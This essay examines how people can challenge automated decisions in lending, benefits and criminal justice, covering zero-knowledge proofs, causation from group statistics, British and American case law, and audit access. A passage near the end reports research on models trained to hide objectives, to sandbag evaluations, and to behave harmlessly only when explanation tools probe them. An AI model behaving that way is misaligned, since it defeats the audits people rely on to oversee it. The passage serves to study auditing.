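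Proofs about software also rely on random checks. The lender breaks the calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, commits to the intermediate results, and answers mathematical challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any step were wrong. A hash function can generate the challenges, so the lender can send the whole proof as a file.

The lender could prove its explanation in the same way. It would show that the committed rule refuses the woman in district 1 on an income of 1,800 and accepts her on 2,000. If she asked about district 2, the lender could prove that answer too, and she would know it came from the same rule that had refused her. An agency like CK's could have proved that it had described its scoring truthfully without giving CK its formula or 25 strangers' files, so its argument about trade secrets would have been weaker. But every answer reveals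 a little of the rule, and someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct a simple one. A lender would probably want to limit how many questions each person could ask.

Commitments would also show which version of a model had refused someone, because the lender would have to publish a new string for every update. In the Child Benefit exercise, a commitment that covered the Home Office's search would have exposed the accidental change from 12 months to five years, because nobody could have produced a valid proof under a 12-month rule for a match based on a trip three years earlier.

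### What the proofs cost

Producing a proof takes much more computing than making the decision, but the amount is manageable for simple models. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Zhang and colleagues tested a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 cases. Proving its accuracy took 250 seconds, or a twentieth of a second per case. A lender might use a scorecard of 20 factors, which is smaller than that tree.

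Runs of large learned models are harder to prove. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) took just under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) reported proving a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model with over 100 million parameters, in less than 25 seconds.

An employer that scored 10,000 job applications with a model of the larger size would need about 2,500 hours of computing to prove every result, or more than 100 days on one machine. It could avoid most of that computing by proving only contested results, as long as it kept the applications, the exact version of the model and the random number.

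The method also covers only what software does. If a caseworker looks at a score and then decides, the lender or agency can prove how it calculated the score, but not how the caseworker reached the decision.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that R(x) = y does not show that the input x is accurate. The mother of three whose file listed two children would have received a valid proof that the rule gave her £145.

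The proof also doesn't show that the rule is fair. If the lender has committed to rule B, the woman in district 1 gets a valid proof of her refusal, just as she would under rule A, and the technique is designed to keep her from telling which rule was used. A lender can commit to a discriminatory rule and follow it faithfully, so Kroll and colleagues treat discrimination as a separate problem.

The lender could go further and prove something about the rule itself, for example that it gives the same result in both districts at every income. This is easy if the program never uses the district. For a learned model, the proof would have to cover every possible file, which is far harder than proving one decision. Proving the model's results on a fixed set of test files may be more realistic, but somebody would still have to choose the files and decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

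The choice of what to prove affects what a reviewer can learn. The lender that refused more people with short credit histories could prove that it never used an applicant's group, but only a proof of each group's refusal rate would reveal the gap between the groups.

The US visa lottery, which Kroll and colleagues use as an example, once failed in a way that no single entrant could have detected. In 2011 the State Department told about 22,000 people that they had won, then annulled the draw because a programming error had picked most of them from the first two days of a month-long entry period. If the department had committed to that program beforehand, it could have sent every entrant a valid proof that the computer had run it as written. Someone who entered in the third week and lost would still have had no reason to suspect an error, because it was visible only in the winners' entry dates.

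## Whether a fault in the system decides the individual's case

The State Department could rerun its visa draw. A lender or benefits office, however, has usually acted on its decisions by the time anyone finds a fault in the system, and the fault may have changed only some of those decisions. Someone who proves the fault may therefore still have to prove that it was the reason she was denied the loan or benefit.

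### One chance in three

The lender refused 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in the other. If an audit has established that a fault caused the whole gap and never prevented a refusal, then without the fault the lender would have refused 200 people in the first group too, so 100 of the 300 were refused because of it. If nobody can tell which 100, each of the 300 has a one in three chance of being among them. A civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, which means a probability above one half. With no other evidence, each of the 300 would lose their case, even though the lender wronged 100 of them.

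In general, if the two refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the share of the first group's refusals that the fault caused is:

(p₁ − p₂) / p₁

This share is above one half only if p₁ is more than twice p₂. If the lender had refused 39 per cent of the first group, the share would be 49 per cent and nobody would win. At 41 per cent, it would be 51 per cent and all 410 refused people could win, including 200 whom the lender would have refused anyway. A small change in the group's refusal rate would therefore decide every claim, and about half the results would be wrong whether the rate was just above or just below 40 per cent.

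We can't tell from the refusal rates alone how many of the 300 refusals the fault caused. If differences in credit history explained half the gap of 100 refusals, the fault would account for only 50 of the 300, or one in six. But if the fault added 180 refusals and prevented 80 others, the gap would still be 100, and the fault would have caused 60 per cent of the refusals.

This is the problem of inferring from a group to an individual. Without the fault, each applicant either would have got the loan or would not, and the one-in-three figure reflects the court's uncertainty about which. Better information can settle the question. Suppose the fault took 5 points off the score of everyone in the first group, and the pass mark is 60. A woman who scored 57 would have passed with 62, while a woman who scored 48 would have failed anyway. If the lender has kept the scores, it could probably sort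 all 300 cases in an afternoon. This would be harder if the model had learned from bad data, because the lender would have to retrain it, and the new version might change some results for unrelated reasons.

### Faults that need no such inference

Some rules are unlawful for everyone they affect, and Universal Credit had one. To make the benefit easy to automate, the regulations counted whatever wages a claimant received in each monthly assessment period, regardless of when she had earned them. Suppose her period ran from the 30th of one month to the 29th of the next, and her employer paid her on the 30th. If 30 May was a Saturday, the employer would pay her on the 29th, so two months' wages would fall in one period and her benefit for that period would drop sharply.

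In the *Johnson* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal held that this was irrational. Lord Sales (2025) recounts in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that the government had argued it needed simple inputs to automate awards for many millions of people. The judges called the result "perverse". A claimant could use payslips, an award notice and a calendar to show how the rule had affected her, without anyone having to compare groups.

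A claimant can also rely on a public body's duty to check its system. In *Bridges*, another 2020 case that Sales discusses, a civil liberties campaigner challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty because they had not satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased or that it had ever misidentified him. However, a ruling like this is of limited use to someone who wants a different decision, because it would establish that nobody had tested the system that refused her, but not whether a test would have made any difference to her.

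### McCleskey and Loomis

The best-known American case on group statistics is about the death penalty. A Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and he was sentenced to death. His lawyers relied on a study in which David Baldus and two colleagues examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. After allowing for 39 non-racial factors, they found that defendants accused of killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those accused of killing black people.

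In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court assumed the study was statistically valid but upheld the sentence 5–4. McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and he had no evidence specific to them. The majority cited his own expert, who testified that the influence of race in a given case "cannot be determined from statistics".

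Yet McCleskey's figures were much stronger than those of the refused loan applicants. In cases that Baldus rated about as serious as McCleskey's, 34.4 per cent of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 14.4 per cent of those with black victims. The formula above gives a share of 58 per cent. Justice Brennan wrote in his dissent that of every 34 defendants sentenced to death in such cases for killing white victims, 20 would not have been if their victims had been black. He thought it more likely than not that the victim's race would decide whether McCleskey was sentenced to death. McCleskey lost because the majority wanted proof of purpose, not because his probability was below one half. Such proof is very hard to get from a jury, since American courts generally don't let jurors testify about their motives.

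The US Supreme Court had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination by employers, but the majority in *McCleskey* distinguished those cases. Georgia's figures came from hundreds of separate juries, each of which could consider almost anything about the defendant and the crime. An employer is a single decision-maker that applies much the same qualifications to everyone in a job and can be asked to explain its decisions. A lender's automated decisions are more like an employer's than like those of many juries in all these respects, so *McCleskey* may be less of an obstacle to challenging automated decisions than it first appears.

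In a constitutional claim against a public body, though, the claimant would still have to prove purpose by showing that officials chose the system at least partly because it would harm her group, and not merely in spite of that harm. Few officials are likely to have bought software for that reason. The majority also worried that such claims would have no clear limit, since researchers might find similar gaps for other sentences, other minorities or even defendants' facial features.

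In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state relied on information about a group. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when refusing probation and sending him to prison for six years. Loomis objected that the score described people with similar records rather than him, and that he could not check it because the developer kept its method secret.

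The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that the scores were based on group data. It still allowed judges to consider them alongside other evidence, provided they received written warnings about the tool's secrecy and about studies suggesting that it might rate minority offenders too harshly. Loomis's sentence stood, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed it without the score. That may well have been true, but the main evidence on whether the score had mattered was the judge's own account.

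The two cases are in tension, because a prisoner could not use a group pattern to prove what had happened in his case, but the state could use one to predict what another man would do. This is partly justified, since any prediction has to rely on what other people have done, and Wisconsin did not allow the score to be decisive. It would still be odd for a public body to accept a 58 per cent probability as grounds for refusing someone and then dismiss the same figure when she challenges the refusal.

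### What British courts require

A claimant who can't prove what happened in her own case might challenge the system itself. For years English courts allowed this if a system created an unacceptable risk of unfairness. UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court considers asylum claim decided under quashed fast track rules* (2021) describes how the *Detention Action* judgment struck down a fast-track procedure for asylum appeals. The Court of Appeal found that the procedure's short deadlines risked leaving a significant number of people without time to get advice and gather evidence.

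In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), the UK Supreme Court narrowed that approach. A convicted sex offender had challenged guidance on when the police may tell members of the public about an offender's past. He argued that it did not say clearly enough when officers should hear from the offender first. The judges held that guidance is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct, but not merely because someone following it might break the law. In doing so, according to Knight and Moffett (2021), they unanimously overruled a long line of Court of Appeal decisions. (Moffett had represented the Home Secretary.)

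The judges objected that nobody had defined how much risk is unacceptable, and that courts would have to carry out statistical exercises for which they are poorly equipped. The judges thought a court should be able to judge a policy on the day it comes out, before there are any statistics, by comparing its instructions to officials with what the law requires.

That test should work quite well for simple software. If the regulations set an earnings limit of £200 and the program uses £150, a judge can compare the two. The test is much less suitable for a learned model, because the model may contain no readable rule to compare with the law, and its effects on different groups may appear only after thousands of decisions. The judges still left some room for challenges to a system, because a policy is unlawful if it is clear from the outset that it will cause officials to treat "a material and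 identifiable number of cases" unlawfully. Belfast families who flew out and came home by land might have fitted that description, since HMRC could have predicted that its data would miss their return.

The judges also said that someone who has actually suffered unfair treatment is entitled to redress, whether or not a policy caused it. Two months later, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of TN (Vietnam)) v Secretary of State* (2021) showed what a person has to prove when the system's unfairness is undisputed. TN had lost an asylum appeal under an earlier version of the fast-track rules, eight days after the Home Secretary refused her claim. She argued that the tribunal's decision was automatically void because the rules were unlawful. The barristers' chambers 1COR (2021) put the number of appeals heard under those rules at 10,000.

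TN lost because the judges held that a system can create an unacceptable risk of unfairness without treating everyone unfairly, so each person has to show that the rules made their own hearing unfair. TN's solicitors had never asked for more time, and she said she had produced evidence late mainly because traffickers had threatened her, rather than because the deadlines were short.

But the UK Supreme Court did not require her to show that she would have won under fair rules. Lady Arden said that a person is entitled to a fair hearing even if her appeal would have failed. In the loan example, treating the biased assessment as the wrong, rather than the loss of a loan, raises the number of people harmed from 100 to all 1,000 in the first group, including the 700 whom the lender accepted. A refused applicant could then prove the wrong by showing that the fault had lowered her score, and ask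 for a fresh decision. She would still face the one-in-three problem if she wanted compensation for losing the loan.

### Lord Sales's proposals

Lord Sales was a judge in both cases and co-wrote the judgment in *R (A)*. In his November 2025 lecture, he still advised caution about judging a system by its overall risk of unfairness. He suggested changing court procedure instead, by shifting the burden of proof, grouping similar cases, requiring candour earlier and relaxing time limits.

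If there are signs of a systemic problem, Sales would make the public authority explain how its system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's case, because the authority has this information and the claimant does not. He cites an environmental group that said it could not afford security for the other side's legal costs. The group failed because it had said nothing about supporters who might have been able to pay.

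In TN's case, he rejected any presumption that a decision under the fast-track rules was unfair. The new burden is still compatible with that judgment if it only requires an explanation of the system. TN knew better than anyone why her evidence was late, whereas a refused applicant doesn't know how a model assessed her file.

If the lender in the example were a public body, shifting the burden of proof could make the results better or worse. Suppose nobody can identify the 100 people whom the fault harmed. If the applicants have the burden, all 300 lose and the court gets 100 cases wrong. If the lender has it, all 300 win and the court gets 200 wrong. The ordinary rule, which puts the burden on the applicants, therefore produces fewer errors. But a lender can often identify the 100 by removing the fault and rerunning the files, and it has little reason to do so while it wins by default. If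 shifting the burden led it to rerun them, the court could get all 300 cases right.

The weak point is deciding what counts as a sign of a systemic problem. A gap between two groups can be due to chance or to a lawful criterion, so if any gap were enough, authorities would spend a great deal defending sound systems. Judges would also have to assess the statistics they were told to avoid in *R (A)*. An authority whose model nobody understands might lose even when its decisions were right, though it could have avoided that risk by choosing a simpler model. Following Tomlinson and colleagues, Sales raises the possibility that the standard of review could vary with a system's opacity.

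Grouping cases would let a court examine a shared algorithm once. It would also help with compensation, because the total harm is easier to establish than who suffered it. If the fault cost 100 of the 300 applicants a loan, and each lost £900 as a result, it did £90,000 of damage. A court could award £300 to each of the 300 applicants. The lender would then pay the right total, but the 100 harmed applicants would recover only a third of their loss, and the other 200 would receive money even though the fault hadn't harmed them.

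A single pilot case is riskier. With the fault that took off 5 points, a pilot claimant who scored 48 would lose and one who scored 57 would win, so the choice of claimant could mislead everyone waiting for the result. The authority might also end the case by correcting that one person's record, much as New Zealand's Ministry of Justice did in *Yorston*. People can join a group only if they know the same software refused them.

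Public authorities have a duty of candour in judicial review, which means they must explain the relevant facts to the court, including any that are unhelpful to them. This duty replaces the disclosure orders common in other litigation. Judges disagree about whether it applies before a claim begins. Sales thinks it should for automated decisions, because a claimant needs to know how the system works before she can persuade a judge that she has an arguable case. Tomlinson and colleagues note that applications for disclosure at that stage rarely succeed at present.

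Authorities would probably reply that they could receive thousands of such requests, many from people with no real case. Lord Bingham warned that disclosure can be "costly, time-consuming, oppressive and unnecessary". A more basic limitation is that the duty largely relies on authorities to police themselves. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a challenge to the way the Home Office decided which unaccompanied children in France could come to Britain. The department left out evidence, which effectively misled the High Court on three points. The Court of Appeal later called this a serious breach of the duty, though not necessarily a deliberate one. An authority also can't disclose what it doesn't know. If a family had asked HMRC in August 2025 how far back the Home Office was searching, even an honest official would probably have said 12 months.

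The time limit can prevent a claimant from relying on evidence that builds up slowly. She must apply promptly, and within three months of the grounds for her claim arising, unless the court grants an extension. Suppose a public lender decides 20 applications from each group a month. It would take more than seven months to distinguish a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups clearly from chance, and by then anyone refused in the first month would be too late to apply without an extension. Sales wants judges to grant extensions more readily in such cases.

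Authorities eventually need to know that their decisions are final, and old records may no longer exist. In TN's case, Sales said that claimants must act reasonably quickly once they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, that they have grounds. The court had let her bring her claim about a year after the tribunal's decision because the judgments she relied on came later. If judges treated the publication of an audit in the same way, they could extend the time limit for people who could not have discovered the fault earlier, but not for people who had simply waited.

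### What to do about past decisions

If one automated decision is unlawful, there may be thousands more like it. Sales quotes judges who said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos results, but he found it hard to identify a case in which a court expected chaos and still granted a remedy. In several cases, courts treated the public consequences as a further reason to refuse a remedy.

A court could suspend the system, which is much easier to justify when the system takes payments away than when it awards them. If HMRC had suspended its airline matching in October 2025, eligible families would have kept their Child Benefit, and some ineligible people would have kept it too. If a judge suspended the software that calculates Universal Credit, millions of people could have to wait for money.

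An order to repair the system by a deadline would avoid that disruption, but the authority would keep using software it knew to be faulty. A court could reduce the harm by requiring staff to check refusals in the affected group until the repair was finished. Even a perfect repair would not help the people the authority had already refused.

Someone has to reopen old cases to help the people the fault has already harmed. Under the approach in TN's case, each person must apply and show what went wrong. If 30 of the 300 refused applicants did so, about 10 would probably be people the fault had harmed, and the other 90 it had harmed would get nothing. The people least able to apply may also have some of the strongest claims. Blair wrote *Statement on the Supreme Court's judgement in R (TN (Vietnam))* for a charity that supports survivors of torture and trafficking. She thought that setting the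 asylum decisions aside automatically would have particularly helped those survivors, but stressed that people with ongoing claims could still apply individually.

The judges had a practical reason for caution, since each of the 10,000 asylum appeals might have needed a new hearing. Rerunning software usually costs much less than holding hearings. A court could order the authority to remove the fault, rerun all 300 refusals and write to everyone whose result had changed. About 100 people would then get their loans, the other 200 would be refused by a system without the fault, and nobody would have to prove anything about her own case. When a rule is wrong for everyone, the authority may just have to return the money, as Australia did for more than 381,000 people after its Robodebt scheme wrongly assumed that welfare recipients earned the same amount in every period.

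A full rerun might also identify people who got loans only because of the fault. Taking those loans back would harm people who had done nothing wrong and had probably spent the money, so a court would do better to limit the order to refusals.

Rerunning the files is impossible if the authority didn't keep them, as with the Settlement Scheme's automated checks. It may also come too late. An employer will have filled the job, and a family refused a mortgage may have lost the house to another buyer. Money is then the only remedy. If the court can't tell from the scores whom the fault harmed, it has to choose between paying nobody, paying everyone in full and paying each person a third.

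## What technical knowledge a review takes and who has it

Rerunning 300 loan files is easy for someone who has the files, the old version of the model and permission to use both. A refused applicant usually has none of these. How much that matters depends on what she needs to find out. A lawyer can answer some questions about software with simple arithmetic, but even the people who built the software may be unable to answer others.

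A reviewer may want to answer any of four questions. The times below are rough estimates for a benefits or lending system of ordinary size whose owner cooperates.

| Question | Materials | Skills | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule match the law? | The regulations, a description of the program's rules, test cases | Knowledge of the law and careful logic | Days or weeks |
| Did the software run as written? | Error logs, transaction records, the exact code | Software engineering | Weeks or months |
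| Is the model accurate and fair across groups? | Many past cases, with outcomes and group membership | Statistics and knowledge of the field | Weeks, once the data exist |
| Why did a learned model give this output? | The model, the person's file, ideally the training data | Machine learning | Hours for a rough answer, possibly never for a full one |

Cooperation is a big assumption. In several of the cases below, getting hold of the materials was harder and more expensive than reading them.

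### Does the rule match the law?

Programs that apply written rules are the easiest to check. Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use one called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes it as a "no-code" rule engine, meaning people can enter rules without programming, and reports that legal experts validate the coded version of the law. Someone outside the municipality who knows welfare law could probably do much of that validation from a clear description of the rules.

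A Spanish case shows how much outsiders can do. Spain discounts electricity bills for groups including pensioners, large families and people on low incomes. The discount was 25 or 40 per cent, according to the market regulator, CNMC (2018). Energy companies check applicants with BOSCO, a program created by a government ministry. Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, found the rules so confusing that in 2018 it built an online calculator with the regulator to tell people whether they qualified. By July 2019 the calculator had helped over 300,000 people, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019).

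The calculator let people check independently whether the law entitled them to the discount. Anyone it found eligible but BOSCO refused had reason to suspect a mistake, though she might also have entered the wrong income. Dozens of people who thought BOSCO had wrongly refused them called Civio, which then asked the ministry for the program's technical documents and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the release of the documents but not the code. The documents were enough to show that the program's design excluded people who were entitled to the discount.

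AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* gives an example. A retired widow applies on the ground of low income, but her income is over the limit. She may still qualify because of her status, but BOSCO would reject her without checking. The law in effect asks whether she has a low income *or* the right status, and the program asks only about the income. Those two conditions produce four kinds of applicant, and the program gets three of them right:

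| Applicant who applies on income | Under the law | BOSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, qualifying status | Accepted | Accepted |
| Low income, no qualifying status | Accepted | Accepted |
| Higher income, qualifying status | Accepted | Refused |
| Higher income, no qualifying status | Refused | Refused |

A tester who skipped the third row would have approved the program. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 kinds of applicant, which is too many to check by hand but easy for a computer. A reviewer can write a second version of the rules straight from the regulations, run every combination through both versions and examine only the cases where the results differ. For amounts of money, she should test just below and just above each limit. The benefits program that used an earnings limit of £150 instead of £200 would pay someone earning £149 correctly but someone earning £151 slightly too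 little. This method misses any mistake that both versions share, so someone who has not seen the first version should write the second.

None of this shows how many people the fault hurt. AlgorithmWatch reported over half a million refusals and blamed the software for only some of them. A design document also can't show whether the programmers followed it, so Civio kept asking for the code.

Civio lost twice in court when it sought BOSCO's source code, and its *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) put the costs it had to pay at €3,500. In the second case, the National Court relied on a report by a ministry IT manager, who warned that attackers with the code might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The court also argued that BOSCO was only a tool in an administrative procedure, so judges could decide whether a refusal was lawful without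 looking at the software. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) quotes this argument at length.

This is largely true for the widow, who needs only her papers and the regulations. But she would have to know that she had a case, and BOSCO gave no reasons for its answers.

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the ministry to release the code. According to Civio's summary of the ruling, the judges were concerned that one programming error could have a "multiplier effect" on thousands of applicants, and noted that no independent authority checked whether such programs worked properly. They accepted that publishing code can create security risks, but wanted evidence of those risks for this particular program. Civio had also offered to see only the lines that determine the decision, so that it could compare them with the legal criteria. Those lines would probably have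 been enough to check whether the rule matches the law.

At the end of 2025, Civio still didn't have the program's code. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) announced a €25,000 grant in August for Civio to find out which public bodies were failing to comply with the ruling and to pick cases for new lawsuits. The case files listed in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the program's functional analysis and use cases, but not its code, and Civio does not appear to have reported any findings from the code. So the publicly known errors were found through refused applicants and design documents.

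### Did the software run as written?

A design document is much less useful when the design is right but the program doesn't work as designed. British subpostmasters, who run local post offices, had this problem with Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began introducing in 1999. If Horizon showed more cash than there was in the till, the Post Office generally made subpostmasters liable for the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting.

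In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to another branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon, the system Fujitsu ran, recorded the transfer four times, which left her £24,000 short on paper. She knew she had moved the money once, but her only evidence was four entries in her own name. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 similar duplicates over the previous five years. Only Fujitsu could have produced that list, which made her story easy to believe.

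Most of the people the Post Office took to court one at a time had no such list. Lee Castleton defended himself in 2007 without a lawyer or an expert. The judge ordered him to pay about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 for the Post Office's costs. Seema Misra had a computer expert at her 2010 trial, but he never got the full error records, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. At around the same time, Fujitsu and Post Office staff were discussing a bug that had put wrong figures into the accounts of about 60 branches, but the jury never heard about it.

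The main changes in 2019 were in funding and access to technical records. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants sued together, with outside funding, before a judge who specialised in technology disputes. Their expert could work through Fujitsu's Known Error Log and a huge number of incident reports. Both sides' experts agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The judge found that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust.

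People can easily underestimate such bugs because most of Horizon's accounts were correct. Suppose 13,000 branches produce monthly accounts for ten years, or 1.56 million accounts, and bugs cause a shortfall in one of every 10,000. That makes 156 false shortfalls. If theft causes another 300, about a third of the people with an unexplained shortfall are innocent, but a court that hears only that the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time is likely to convict them.

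The claimants paid for this evidence out of their settlement of about £58 million. Legal and funding costs took roughly £46 million, which left an average of a little over £21,000 each. The 2019 judgment didn't decide whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon or disclosed its problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024 instead of waiting for separate appeals.

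In *State v. Chun* (2008), twenty people accused of drink-driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester. Its manufacturer, Draeger, eventually agreed to let specialists examine the source code. Draeger hired one software firm and the defendants hired another.

The defendants' firm criticised much of the code, including how the machine averaged a series of readings. It took the mean of the first two, then the mean of that result and the third reading, and so on. With readings of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.08. The machine's method gives 0.07 after two readings and 0.085 after three, because the last reading counts for half. A difference of that size could matter in New Jersey, where the limit is 0.08, but the readings in a real series may be close together, in which case the two methods give almost the same answer. The state's supreme court did not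 treat the method as a reason to reject the results.

The court accepted that the reviewers had found a real bug. When the first two breath samples disagreed too much, the machine required a third, and a memory error could make it report the wrong final result. The court ordered a correction. In pending cases, lawyers could work out the right figure by hand because the printed report listed the individual measurements. It held that the machine was otherwise reliable enough, subject to some conditions, and the prosecutions went ahead.

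In one of those conditions, the court lowered the minimum breath volume for women over 60 from 1.5 litres to 1.2. Scientific evidence showed that some of them could not blow 1.5 litres, so they risked a charge of refusing the test. A software engineer checking for coding errors would not have found this problem, because the program enforced the 1.5-litre minimum as its designers intended.

A much bigger problem emerged ten years later in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), where the same court excluded results from machines that a police sergeant had calibrated without the required thermometer. The case affected more than 20,000 tests. Nobody could have discovered this from the source code, because the fault was in how one officer did his job.

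### Is the model accurate and fair across groups?

Black-box access is often enough to measure a learned model's accuracy. A statistician with the predictions and outcomes for several thousand past cases can compare error rates between groups without seeing any code. If she can also submit test files, she can change one entry at a time and see how the result changes. The usual obstacle is missing data. Many organisations don't record ethnicity or disability, and a lender has no repayment record for the people it refused.

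But comparing inputs with outputs may not show why a model is bad. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal case from Idaho, the state used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Idaho treated the formula as a trade secret until a judge ordered the state to disclose it. Experts then learned that the state had thrown out around two-thirds of its historical records as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. The judge held in 2016 that the method was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Claimants could have complained about their own budgets for years without learning of the discarded records.

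*Beyond Explanation* (2026) includes the Idaho case in a table that sorts disputes about government benefits by how much access the challengers got. Cases with full access, such as Idaho, tend to be listed as successes, but that doesn't show that access caused the success. The table lists Robodebt as having full access because of the 2023 royal commission, but the Australian government had begun repaying people in 2020. The table also lists one success with no access, in which California reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants in 2021.

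*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. It argues that an auditor who can only send queries will miss faults that her queries don't trigger. Suppose a model wrongly takes 30 points off anyone who has both a certain postcode and a recent gap in employment, and one applicant in 2,000 has both. A random test of 1,000 files has only about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the model is a decision tree, an auditor with white-box access can read the branch that deducts the points.

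Nobody can read a large neural network like that, but white-box access still helps. An auditor can calculate how much a slight change in each input would move the score, and use those figures to guide her search for the files that the model treats worst. She can also retrain the model without a suspicious feature and see which decisions change. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Much of what went wrong in Idaho involved data, documentation or testing. The developer could protect its trade secrets by letting auditors run their tests on its own computers.

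A later experiment gives this argument some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, and because the successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

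Deeper access to a system does not guarantee a successful audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could identify models secretly trained to underperform in tests. The auditors could not reliably tell these from normal models, even when they could examine the models' internals. Most benefits offices use simpler systems that have not been trained to deceive anyone. For a scorecard with 20 factors, a list of the weights and a good set of past cases would probably give an auditor most of what she needs.

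### Why did a learned model give this output?

The refused person is the most likely to ask this question, which is also the hardest to answer well. Popular tools such as SHAP divide a score among the features in someone's file. SHAP's method is to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and assign each feature the average change it makes to the score.

Suppose a lender's model deducts 20 points if an applicant has both a new job and a new address, and nothing if she has only one of them. For an applicant with both, an explanation tool that adds the job first attributes none of the deduction to the job and all 20 points to the address. If it adds the address first, it attributes all 20 to the job. Averaging the two results gives 10 points for each. She might reasonably conclude that staying at her old address would have raised her score by 10 points, but it would have raised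 it by 20. The tool's calculation is correct, but it measures each factor's average contribution across the two orders, not the effect of changing that factor alone.

With only black-box access, she also has to trust that the model behaves normally while the tool is testing it. Explanation tools send a model many artificial files, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real defendants' files but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial one. The tools then tended to explain the model's decisions by the harmless rule.

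White-box access prevents that trick because the auditor can see which calculation produced the real result. If the model is a scorecard, the calculation explains the result, so the Vienna court's expert could sensibly ask for the formula behind CK's credit score. If it is a neural network with millions of parameters, the auditor can reproduce every step and still be unable to say in a sentence why the applicant failed. She can, however, test particular suspicions, such as whether the model relied on a false entry about a court judgment, by removing the entry and running the file again. For most individual disputes, such a test is probably more useful than a complete explanation, but it requires someone to suspect a specific cause first.

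### Lawyers without experts

American public defenders, who represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer, may be the people who most often have to challenge government software on someone else's behalf. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defence about tools such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

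Some of the lawyers didn't know there was any software to challenge. Police might tell them only that a witness had picked their client out of a set of photographs, without mentioning that facial recognition had put the client's photograph there. DNA laboratory reports sometimes indicated that software had been used, but in phrases the lawyers didn't recognize. When lawyers did ask for details, the records were sometimes missing. One interviewee requested a company's bug reports and learned that there weren't any. Another said police kept only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results.

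The DNA programs illustrate why a lawyer needs more than the printed result. They report a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | prosecution's account) / P(evidence | alternative account)

The top line of the likelihood ratio is how probable the DNA evidence would be if, say, the defendant and two strangers had left it. The bottom line might be how probable it would be if three strangers had. If the defence thinks that the defendant's brother left the DNA, the bottom line should be calculated for the brother and two strangers instead. Brothers share much of their DNA, so the ratio could fall enormously. Only someone with the program, usually the laboratory, can recalculate it. Several interviewees thought their laboratory sided with the prosecution, and asking for a new calculation could reveal the defence's strategy to the prosecutor.

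Judges and jurors also struggled with the numbers. One interviewee described jurors who heard a ratio of 800 octillion and took it for certainty. Some judges admitted results from the new DNA programs because they trusted traditional DNA tests, a different method that is reliable for a good sample from one person.

All the defenders in Jin and Salehi's study said they relied on expert witnesses, but finding one was hard. Many specialists worked for the software companies or the government. In one area, the court didn't pay experts until the end of a case. One lawyer said that having experts in the office was "night and day" compared with not having them, but few offices could afford it. Jin and Salehi also cite a report that some New Orleans defenders had caseloads that left them only seven minutes per client.

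When lawyers got close to examining a program, prosecutors sometimes dropped the evidence or offered a good plea deal. That helped the client, and the lawyer had a duty to take any offer seriously. But nobody then learned whether the program worked, so the next defendant's lawyer had to start from nothing.

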